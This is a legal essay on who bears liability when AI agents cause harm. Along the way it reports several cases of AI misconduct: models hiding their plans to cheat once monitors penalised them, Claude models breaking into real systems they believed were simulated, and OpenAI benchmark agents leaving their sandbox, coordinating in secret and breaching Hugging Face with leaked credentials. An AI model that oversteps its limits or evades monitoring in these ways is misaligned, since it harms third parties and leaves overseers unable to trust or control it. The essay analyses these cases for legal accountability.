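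A court should therefore give much more weight to a trace that mentions the lack of permission than to one that doesn't. A trace that omits it is stronger evidence that the model didn't consider it when the task is complicated. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they had to write it down to solve the problem. A break-in that takes dozens of steps is closer to those problems than to a question with a hint about answer B.

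A model's training also affects whether its reasoning traces reveal its plans. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning them. A company that trained its agent this way could produce traces in court that showed no sign of wrongdoing, and the judge would need to know that the training could explain this.

Traces can also be evidence about people. If an engineer at A read the words about the default password and left the agent running, the engineer knew of the danger, whatever the words show about the model.

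### What "reckless" means in Anthropic's assessment

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

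"Discounting" evidence could mean consciously disregarding a known risk, as recklessness requires, or explaining the evidence away and concluding that everything was simulated. A human tester who honestly reached that conclusion, however foolishly, would be negligent at most.

Ward and colleagues discuss an old philosophical example that makes the same point about intention. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Similarly, a model that mistook a real company's server for a simulated one intended to enter that server, but didn't intend to enter a real company's system.

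Experiments could help separate the two readings. If a model stops as soon as testers tell it that the target is real, it was probably acting on a mistake. If it carries on, its belief that the target was simulated made no difference, and its behaviour is closer to recklessness or worse. Testers could also tell it there is a 1%, 10% or 50% chance that the target is real, and see at what probability it stops.

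Engineers can call behaviour "reckless" without settling whether a model can itself be reckless, because they need a name for behaviour they want to train away. The word isn't a legal finding about the model, and still less about Anthropic's staff, whose fault would depend on what they knew about the internet connection and when.

### Using the machine to judge the people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, deny that an AI system can have a guilty mind, but would still examine its workings for evidence about the people behind it. They call their method a "permeable legal fiction". It is meant to let a court look through the system to those people, whereas treating a company as a person can shield the people inside it.

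They propose three proxies. The system's *goal-directedness* stands in for intent, so a court would examine what its developers rewarded it for. Its *predictive processing* stands in for foresight, and the evidence would include risk scores and warnings in its logs. Its *safety architecture* shows how much care its developers took, measured by the Hand formula and by practices such as adversarial testing.

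The first proxy works well when the developer's objective rewards the wrongful act itself. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a system rewarded for getting round copyright protections, which would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe. They think that a goal such as maximising engagement "at all costs" might be evidence only of recklessness or negligence. A rewarded its agent for finishing programming jobs, as any coding company would. That objective does not show a wish to break into anything, though it might show that A never penalised the agent for trying.

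The second proxy, the knowledge embedded in a model's training data, is more doubtful. Mukherjee and Chang would count it, so that a developer who trains on data reflecting a known risk can't later claim ignorance of that risk. But data drawn from much of the internet includes descriptions of nearly every kind of accident, and treating the developer as aware of them all would turn recklessness into strict liability. Their term "constructive knowledge" means what a developer should have known, which fits negligence. For recklessness, a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody was aware of the risk.

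The third proxy is close to the ordinary test for a defective design. The proposal is therefore most useful as a list of what a claimant should request from A: the reward function, the risk logs and the records of safety testing.

### Intent as a legal label

Gervais and Nay go further and would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional. They argue that the law has never required courts to find a real mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have convinced a reasonable buyer. Courts also attribute intentions to companies.

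Under this "functional" view, judges would consider five factors:

- how much the system does on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for example because children use it

The answer could vary between areas of law, so an agent's act might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. Gervais and Nay separate a system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct, and in their scheme people are always ultimately responsible.

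In 50 trials testing persistence, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system in an environment sabotaged with missing software, permission errors and corrupted files. Some agents gave up, but none switched to a different goal. Agents finished more often under the harshest conditions than under mild ones, apparently because small fixes could not work and they had to find a completely new approach.

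These results are good evidence that agents pursue goals, and they give deployers reason to expect that an obstacle may not stop an agent. They don't show that an agent intends the *harm* it does along the way, because nothing in the trials required it to hurt anyone.

The last two factors have little to do with intention in any sense. An agent doesn't become more purposeful because nobody can explain it or because its users are children. These are reasons to make somebody pay, and a court could use them to justify strict liability or a lighter burden of proof. Calling the result "intent" is tolerable when a court is deciding whether a contract binds a company, but it would be dangerous if the label then helped to convict one of A's managers of an intentional crime.

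### The argument that all the intentions are human

Hilbert rejects the search for intentions in the machine. Every machine-learning system begins with an objective that a person chose, and other people choose the data, the setting and the request, so the output is a composite of their intentions. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose maker chose the odds but not how it would land. The output would stop reflecting human intentions only if a system could replace its own objective with one independent of human input, which no existing system can do. Ayres and Balkin likewise treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions.

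This argument is persuasive about responsibility, since somebody did choose to build the die and roll it, but it is less persuasive about intention. The people who trained the first CoinRun agent wanted it to collect coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level. If the agent can be said to have had a goal, none of them had chosen that goal. Hilbert would reply, correctly, that the result still came from their decisions. But we don't usually say that people intend everything that comes from their decisions, and Hilbert accepts that a maker may be only reckless or negligent about a particular result.

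Courts may not need to resolve the disagreement. The claim that an agent was "after" the library helps explain and predict what it did, and an investigator can test it. Whether the agent's intention involved anything more would matter for blaming the agent, but much less for deciding what A should have expected.

### How ordinary people see a guilty robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people would ascribe guilty states of mind to an AI system. They used answers from 513 Americans who each read a story about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season left many people ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the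 fertiliser and nobody suffered.

Participants rated the wrongness of the act and Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7. Both ratings depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on which type of agent Jarvis was. The effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) for knowledge was 0.189 for wrongness and 0.219 for blame, compared with 0.001 and 0.038 for type of agent.

Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might say a robot "knew" something only as a figure of speech, so they also offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants didn't favour these wordings any more for the robot than for the human. They were reluctant to say that any of the three agents *wanted* to pollute the water, even when the agent knew that it would.

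One odd difference was that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. This effect was only just statistically significant when the robot knew of the danger, and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible.

One story about a robot "who can take his own decisions" is not enough to predict how a jury would view a coding agent. Still, if jurors readily accept that a machine "knew", a judge may need to warn them that the machine's knowledge does not automatically count as A's knowledge.

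### Punishing the model

Under the boldest proposals, the AI system itself could be guilty of a crime. In Hallevy's third model, "direct liability", a system can meet the mental requirement of a crime much as a person does. It counts as knowing a fact if it has received and analysed the data, and as having intent if it acts towards a goal. For AI systems, Hallevy suggests deletion in place of the death penalty and a period out of service in place of prison.

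Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch make a more careful case in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, which deals with what they call "hard AI crime". Ashton describes this as an algorithm learning to do something criminal that no programmer or owner told it to do. Abbott and Sarch argue that punishing the system could express society's condemnation of what happened to the victim, and that the conceptual objections don't rule this out. But they conclude that the disadvantages outweigh the benefits for now. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with wider civil liability, and suggest that the law could require a named "responsible person" for an AI system.

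Gervais and Nay reject direct guilt because an AI system can't be deterred or shamed, and any financial loss falls on its developer or deployer. It is also unclear what a court would delete. Deleting only the copy that broke into the server would leave identical copies running. Deleting the whole model would take away A's product and deprive A's customers of a service that is harmless in 49,999 runs out of 50,000. That might be a sensible safety order, but calling it punishment adds little except condemnation, which the victim might rather see directed at A.

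### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that the law will have to influence AI agents directly, whether or not they have minds. Their argument begins with a practical problem, which they illustrate with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the agent that approved the connection.

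Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which identifies a lasting agent with coherent goals. Holding humans liable requires only thin identity, but Arbel and colleagues argue that human liability won't be enough, because agents will make countless decisions that no human reviews. A sanction can deter an agent directly by interfering with its goals, but only if the sanction is applied to the right agent.

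Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its official actions would need a secure digital certificate, which the managing agent could share with others in limited ways. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a managing agent would have a reason to keep out agents that might waste the company's assets or get it sued. Badly run A-corps would go broke, and those that survived would respond to the threat of damages much as ordinary companies do.

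If an A-corp ran the coding agent, the owner of the hacked server could sue it without having to prove that any human was careless. That is an improvement on employers' liability. But the average break-in costs $500,000, and if the A-corp owns $50,000, the victim will recover at most a tenth of that loss from it. The A-corp's human owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but the victim would then have to argue about human fault again.

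Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent. A slave had no legal personhood but could trade with a fund called the *peculium*. The master was fully liable for dealings he had ordered, and liable for other dealings only up to the value of the fund. A-corps would similarly need minimum assets or compulsory insurance. Otherwise, their owners could run dangerous agents through companies that have no assets to pay damages.

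The deterrent also depends on the agent planning ahead and wanting its company to survive. It would do little to prevent a fault that appears once in 50,000 runs and doesn't result from any calculation of profit. To guard against that fault, the managing agent would have to buy the second model that checks commands, as a human manager at A should.

### Bans on personhood and the Rhode Island bill

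Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws prevent a court from treating A's agent as a defendant, though courts were unlikely to do that even without them. They don't stop a court from using the agent's reasoning trace as evidence or making A pay damages.

The Idaho and Utah laws may not stop A-corps either, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI agents running it. According to Gervais and Nay, the law of several American states already allows an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, HB 469, would go further by barring AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

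Mukherjee and Chang summarise the main worry about AI personhood, which is that developers and deployers could use an artificial "person" to shield themselves from liability. The European Parliament suggested exploring "electronic persons" in 2017, and EU advisory bodies rejected the idea partly for that reason. Banning AI personhood prevents that use, but the victim of an unforeseeable break-in still has nobody to sue.

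A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, S 358, would have made AI developers liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the model, even if the developer had been careful. Liability would have applied when the model did something that would be a tort if a human had done it. The bill would therefore have treated the model's behaviour as a wrong in order to make the developer pay, without making the model a legal person or a defendant.

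The comparison is fairly easy for a break-in, because a human who guessed a stranger's password and copied the files would plainly have meant to get in. It is harder for fraud, because a human who gave a customer the same false figure as an agent might have lied or misread a spreadsheet, and only the lie would be fraud. The jury would have to infer the missing state of mind from what the agent did, and the best evidence would be the restarted runs and reasoning traces.

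## Dividing one loss among developer, deployer and user

Suppose the coding agent breaks into a stranger's server, costing the stranger $500,000. Company A had left out the second model that checks commands, firm B had given the agent unrestricted internet access, and customer C saw it probing the stranger's network and let it continue. The stranger sues all three for negligence. The court has to decide whose carelessness caused the loss and how much each defendant owes.

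### Factual cause

Under the but-for test, a failure is a factual cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. Failures by the developer, deployer and user can all pass this test, because it doesn't single out a main cause.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two gunmen each inflict a fatal wound, both can say that the victim would have died anyway. Casemine, a case-law website, describes a narrow exception in Florida that lets a court consider instead whether each act was a substantial factor in the death.

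Omissions can cause a similar problem for supervised agents. Suppose A left out an alarm for unfamiliar logins, and B had nobody on duty to answer one. Neither the alarm alone nor a person on duty alone would have prevented the loss. Under a literal reading of the but-for test, then, neither company caused it, although the owner would have avoided the loss if both had done their jobs. A judge can avoid this result by treating the two omissions together as the cause.

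### Whether an agent's choice breaks the chain

The law doesn't hold people liable for every consequence of a mistake. American lawyers call the limit proximate cause. It requires the harm to be of a foreseeable kind and also takes account of what other people do after the mistake. An intervening act that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability is called a superseding cause or, in England, a *novus actus interveniens*.

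In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market. Two men in turn picked it up and threw it away from themselves before it exploded in Scott's face and blinded him in one eye. Shepherd had to pay because the other two had only been protecting themselves. By contrast, in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man had made a free and informed choice to take the drug.

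A deliberate crime by someone else doesn't always break the chain of causation in tort. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The decorator was liable because theft was the risk he should have guarded against.

An AI agent's choice shouldn't relieve the people behind it of responsibility, whatever a court thinks about machine intentions. A could argue that the agent's decision to guess a password was an intervening act, since nobody told it to do so. But a free choice normally breaks the chain of causation because it makes somebody else responsible, and nobody else can answer for an AI agent's choice. The break-in is also the danger that A's check and B's restrictions exist to prevent, as theft was in *Stansbie*. If the agent does harm of a kind that nobody could have foreseen,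 the negligence claim fails for that reason, not because the agent acted autonomously.

Instructions that an outsider hides on a web page are a stronger candidate, because a human intended the result. They still wouldn't excuse B if B should have protected the agent against them.

Foreseeing a kind of harm establishes that the developer and the user owed some care. But as *Acting with AI* points out, it doesn't settle how to divide the fault between them.

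### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has dealt with the intervening-act argument by statute. AB 316 became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. That covers A, B and C, so none of them may argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

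The section still lets defendants raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Business groups had worried that the original bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

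The amended wording is slightly odd, because causation and foreseeability are normally elements the claimant must prove, not affirmative defences. A judge probably wouldn't read it as moving the burden of proof to the defendant. According to the committee's analysis, which was written before the amendment, claimants must still prove every element of their case.

A therefore can't argue that it owes nothing because the agent acted by itself. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in, that the check wouldn't have stopped this one, or that B's permissions were to blame. The same logs might support both the forbidden argument and the permitted ones, so judges will have to make sure A's lawyers use them only for the permitted ones.

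The statute bars the autonomy defence, although the committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with it. The ban may matter more when jurors divide the blame. If A could persuade them to assign 30% of the blame to the agent, and each defendant owed only its own share, the owner would lose $150,000 because an agent has no money. A might argue that the agent is an "entity", but that would bring back the defence the statute bars.

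The statute doesn't make anyone liable. If A, B and C had all taken reasonable care, the owner would still lose a negligence claim in California.

### How juries set the shares

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party at fault a percentage of the responsibility, and the percentages add up to 100. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends that jurors consider the nature of each party's conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk or intended the harm, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the loss.

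The grade of fault therefore affects a civil award even when negligence is enough to win the case. If A had known about the break-ins for months and done nothing, its share should be larger than if it had carelessly failed to notice them. Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph of the causal links between people and AI systems to help courts, but no formula turns those links into percentage shares.

The owner may be at fault too. If the server still had its factory password, jurors might put 20% of the blame on the owner, who could then recover at most $400,000. California and New York reduce the award this way however large the claimant's share of the blame is. In most other states, a claimant who bears more than half the blame gets nothing, and in some of them a claimant who bears exactly half also gets nothing.

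### When the deployer can't pay

Suppose the owner did nothing wrong and the jury assigns 40% to A, 45% to B and 15% to C. If all three can pay, A owes $200,000, B $225,000 and C $75,000.

If B is insolvent, the amount the owner can recover depends on the liability rule. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so the owner collects $275,000 and loses the rest. Under *joint and several liability*, the owner can collect the whole $500,000 from any one defendant. The defendant that pays can then claim the others' shares from them, which is called *contribution*.

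Contribution is worth nothing against an insolvent firm, so a good deal depends on whom the owner pursues. If C pays everything and recovers A's $200,000, C is left bearing $300,000, four times its own share. If A pays first and recovers C's $75,000, A bears $425,000. Some states prevent this by *reallocation*, which divides the missing share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault. A's part of B's share is

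$225,000 × 40/55 ≈ $163,600

and C's part is about $61,400.

| | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability with reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $200,000 | $363,600 |
| B (insolvent) | 45% | $0 | $0 |
| C | 15% | $75,000 | $136,400 |
| Owner receives | | $275,000 | $500,000 |

English law uses joint and several liability, and a judge decides how much each defendant should fairly contribute. American states vary. Florida mostly uses several liability. Texas normally makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it bears more than half the blame, so the owner would collect $275,000. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses but not for losses such as pain and suffering.

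The argument for joint liability is that somebody has to bear the risk of B's insolvency, and the owner is the only one of the four who did nothing wrong. This is a good argument for holding A jointly liable, because A chose to supply B and could have checked whether B was insured, but it is weaker for C, who ordered a single programming job. A legislature could make developers and commercial deployers jointly liable but leave private users severally liable. A would then pay $425,000 and C $75,000.

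### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided a loss between a careless user and a developer. The facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

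McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't warn him about them or apply its emergency brakes. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee admitted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, but testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and setting off again with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer, the steering part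 of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

The victims' side argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the emergency brakes respond to obstacles outside the lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it.

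The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), $19.5 million of Tesla's share was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

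Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Because liability was several, Tesla did not have to pay his share of about $86 million. The article also notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible would have collected nothing from Tesla.

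Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked that court to set the judgment aside or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. He argued that excessive awards deter useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

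Tesla argues that punitive damages shouldn't be available, because Florida requires something close to a reckless disregard for human life. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, which Tesla calls materially identical. Tesla also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages it owes, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution limits them to about $43 million.

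Tesla's 33% share of the fault only compares its conduct with that of the driver, McGee. A company can behave outrageously and still bear the smaller share if the driver behaved even worse. The objection in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury blamed mainly the driver is therefore weak. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes a better argument, that Tesla followed the industry standards of 2019, which bears directly on whether Tesla was reckless.

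If the verdict on liability survives, it will be a useful example for claimants against companies like A and B. McGee was extremely careless, but the jury still found Tesla liable, and Tesla had records of his earlier inattention. B would be in a similar position if its logs showed that a customer approved every warning unread and B kept accepting the approvals.

### Comparing an intentional wrong with a careless one

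McGee and Tesla were accused of comparable things, but it is much harder to compare carelessness with a deliberate crime. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown gunman shot a man in a shop's car park, and the victim sued the shop and the landowner for poor security. Jurors asked to divide the blame would naturally put nearly all of it on the gunman, and the victim would then collect almost nothing. The Florida Supreme Court held that the careless defendants couldn't use the gunman's share to reduce their own.

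The *Restatement* allows the comparison but protects the victim by making a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against a particular intentional wrong jointly liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share, in addition to its own. Suppose C orders the agent to rob a rival's server and then disappears, and the jury assigns 80% to C and 10% each to A and B. Under pure several liability, the rival collects $100,000. Under the *Restatement*'s rule, it can collect up to $450,000 from either A or B and the remaining $50,000 from the other, if both were at fault for failing to prevent that kind of misuse.

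Different problems arise if a court classes the *agent's* act as intentional when no person wanted the break-in. If the court gave the agent its own share, nobody would pay that part of the loss. If it treated the intention as B's, B would become an intentional wrongdoer even though it was careless at most. Under the *Restatement*, intentional wrongdoers are liable for the whole loss, and many states don't let them claim contribution, so B might have to pay $500,000 and recover nothing from A. B's insurer might also refuse to pay, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended. If the insurer refused and B had few assets of its own, the owner would be worse off too.

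A court could still treat the agent's behaviour as deliberate when deciding whether a wrong took place, as the Rhode Island bill would have done. But it should divide the loss according to what A, B and C themselves knew and did.

### Moving the loss by contract

A, B and C can also agree in advance to divide the loss differently. An *indemnity* is a right to recover from someone else what one has had to pay, and most commercial indemnities come from contracts. A's standard terms might require B to cover any outsider's claim that arises from B's use of the agent, and B's terms might pass the same obligation on to C.

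These promises don't bind the server's owner, who never agreed to them and can still sue A. They change who bears the loss afterwards. If all three can pay, A pays the owner its $200,000 and reclaims it from B, which ends up $425,000 poorer. If B is insolvent, the indemnity is worth little, and A bears about the same loss as it would without it. A contract may also cap what A owes B, perhaps at one year's fees, so that B can't recover most of its own losses caused by a faulty model.

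Baker McKenzie advises companies along the AI supply chain to allocate and document their responsibilities, because California's statute preserves arguments about comparative fault. Developers sometimes indemnify their customers. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to cover certain business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, because worried customers might otherwise not have bought the products.

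A private user like C has no such bargaining power and will probably accept the terms unread. In the UK, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured individual. American courts often refuse to enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence unless the clause is very clear.

An indemnity can improve safety if it puts the loss on the party with the cheapest precaution. In an earlier version of the example, B could narrow the agent's permissions for $100,000 a year, while A's check cost $600,000 and prevented the same break-ins. Making B pay for the loss encourages the cheaper measure. But if only retraining would fix the fault, an indemnity from B removes much of A's reason to retrain the model. B could insist on a lower price for a dangerous model, but only if it knew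 how often the model broke in.

### The loss that remains when everyone takes care

Percentages of fault cannot divide a loss when nobody was at fault. Even after A buys the check, the agent causes about $200,000 of damage a year. Economists call this the residual loss, and under a negligence rule the owners of the servers bear it.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) why it matters who bears the residual loss. Courts can enforce precautions they can observe, but whoever bears that loss also has a reason to take precautions that courts can't assess and to do less of the risky activity. The developer can retrain the model, raise its price or withdraw it, whereas a stranger whose server an agent might enter can't do much about how often other people run agents.

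Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi applied this reasoning to robots in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). Under their rule, operators and victims are liable for their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen even when both took care. This gives the manufacturer a reason to invest in research that makes its robots safer than a court could demand. In the agent's case, A would pay if B and C had been careful, but B would pay if it had set careless permissions.

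Ordinary damages can't put the whole residual loss on more than one party. Suppose company A could spend $60,000 a year on research that would prevent half of the remaining damage, saving $100,000. Company B could spend $30,000 on closer monitoring that would prevent a different quarter, saving $50,000. Both measures would save more than they cost, but a court couldn't easily tell whether either company had spent the money.

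If A bears the whole $200,000, it pays for the research, but B has no reason to pay for the monitoring. If they split the loss equally, A would save only $50,000 by spending $60,000 on research, and B would save only $25,000 by spending $30,000 on monitoring, so neither would spend the money. A division that looks fair can therefore be worse for strangers than putting the whole loss on A.

In 2020, Shavell proposed a way around this for autonomous vehicles. Each party involved in a crash would pay the state the full loss. A and B would then both buy their precautions, because each would save the full value of the harm it prevented. The server's owner would receive nothing from them and would need insurance or a public fund, which makes it hard to persuade victims to accept the scheme.

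A contract between A and B may do nearly as well. If A bears the residual loss, the monitoring is worth $50,000 a year to A and costs B $30,000, so A could offer B a $40,000 discount for doing it. If A hosted the model and could see the logs, it could check that B was doing the monitoring. If B ran a downloaded copy on its own machines, A would have to take B's word for it.

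## The 2026 Hugging Face attack, judged at each grade of fault

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had trained the models and was running them on its own computers, so it was both developer and deployer, and it didn't need a contract with another company to see what the agents were doing. Its own staff had also set the task. The main question is therefore how seriously OpenAI itself was at fault.

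### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and the other was a research prototype it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a software weakness. The agents worked in a sandbox, a set of isolated computers without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it includes in customers' models, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

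The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents left messages for one another on an internal server, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They reached the internet through flaws in that server's software and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's own systems and copied private data and code.

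The break-in didn't help the agents cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the answer, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. The company described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). It found no evidence that the agents had altered public models or datasets (Virtualization Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

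California has since sued OpenAI, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 carried out the attack.

A more important disagreement is about how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to California, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day. Even by that account, the alert came six days after the intrusion ended.

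OpenAI called the sandbox "highly isolated", while California calls it "flawed and exploitable" and the attack "entirely foreseeable".

### Intent and the federal hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in this offence in 1986 to exclude people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute for such hacks.

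Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued the opposing case at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. He is right about the conduct, but replacing the agent with an employee also adds the missing intent. An employee who did these things would have meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, and a court could have attributed that intention to OpenAI, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

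OpenAI did tell its agents to break into computers, as a prosecutor could point out, but only into test machines that it was entitled to attack. Similarly, someone who hires a locksmith to test his front door doesn't intend a burglary if the locksmith then opens the neighbour's.

Cohen and her co-authors, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a case against a company in OpenAI's position is plausible. They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many computers. He hadn't meant to crash them, but the court upheld his conviction because the statute required only that he meant to access them. The lawyers also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car.

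Neither case solves this problem, because Morris designed his program to enter other people's machines and Porsche chose to send the update. The clause on recklessness doesn't solve it either, since it applies only if somebody *intentionally* accessed the computer. Cohen and colleagues argue that the clause could cover a company that switches off safeguards while its agents still have a route to outside networks, but recklessness about what the agents would do isn't enough.

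Hugging Face would meet the same obstacle in a civil claim, since the Act gives damages only to victims of a violation. The Act also expressly rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, and a court might well apply that exclusion to a badly trained model.

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the statute against people who use AI to break into computers. That may affect which cases prosecutors investigate, but an executive order can't remove an element of a crime.

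### Knowledge and California's hacking statute

Section 502 of California's Penal Code is easier to satisfy. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. Because causing access is enough, there is no need to find a human who typed the commands, and the section doesn't require intent. The nonprofit LASST has relied on it in a suit over the attack.

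A claimant would still have to show what OpenAI knew and when. By 20 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had probably been inside Hugging Face's systems, but the intrusion was over by then. Before 11 July, it could have known only that such an intrusion might happen. Section 502 also gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, so a claimant other than Hugging Face or its users may have trouble bringing a claim.

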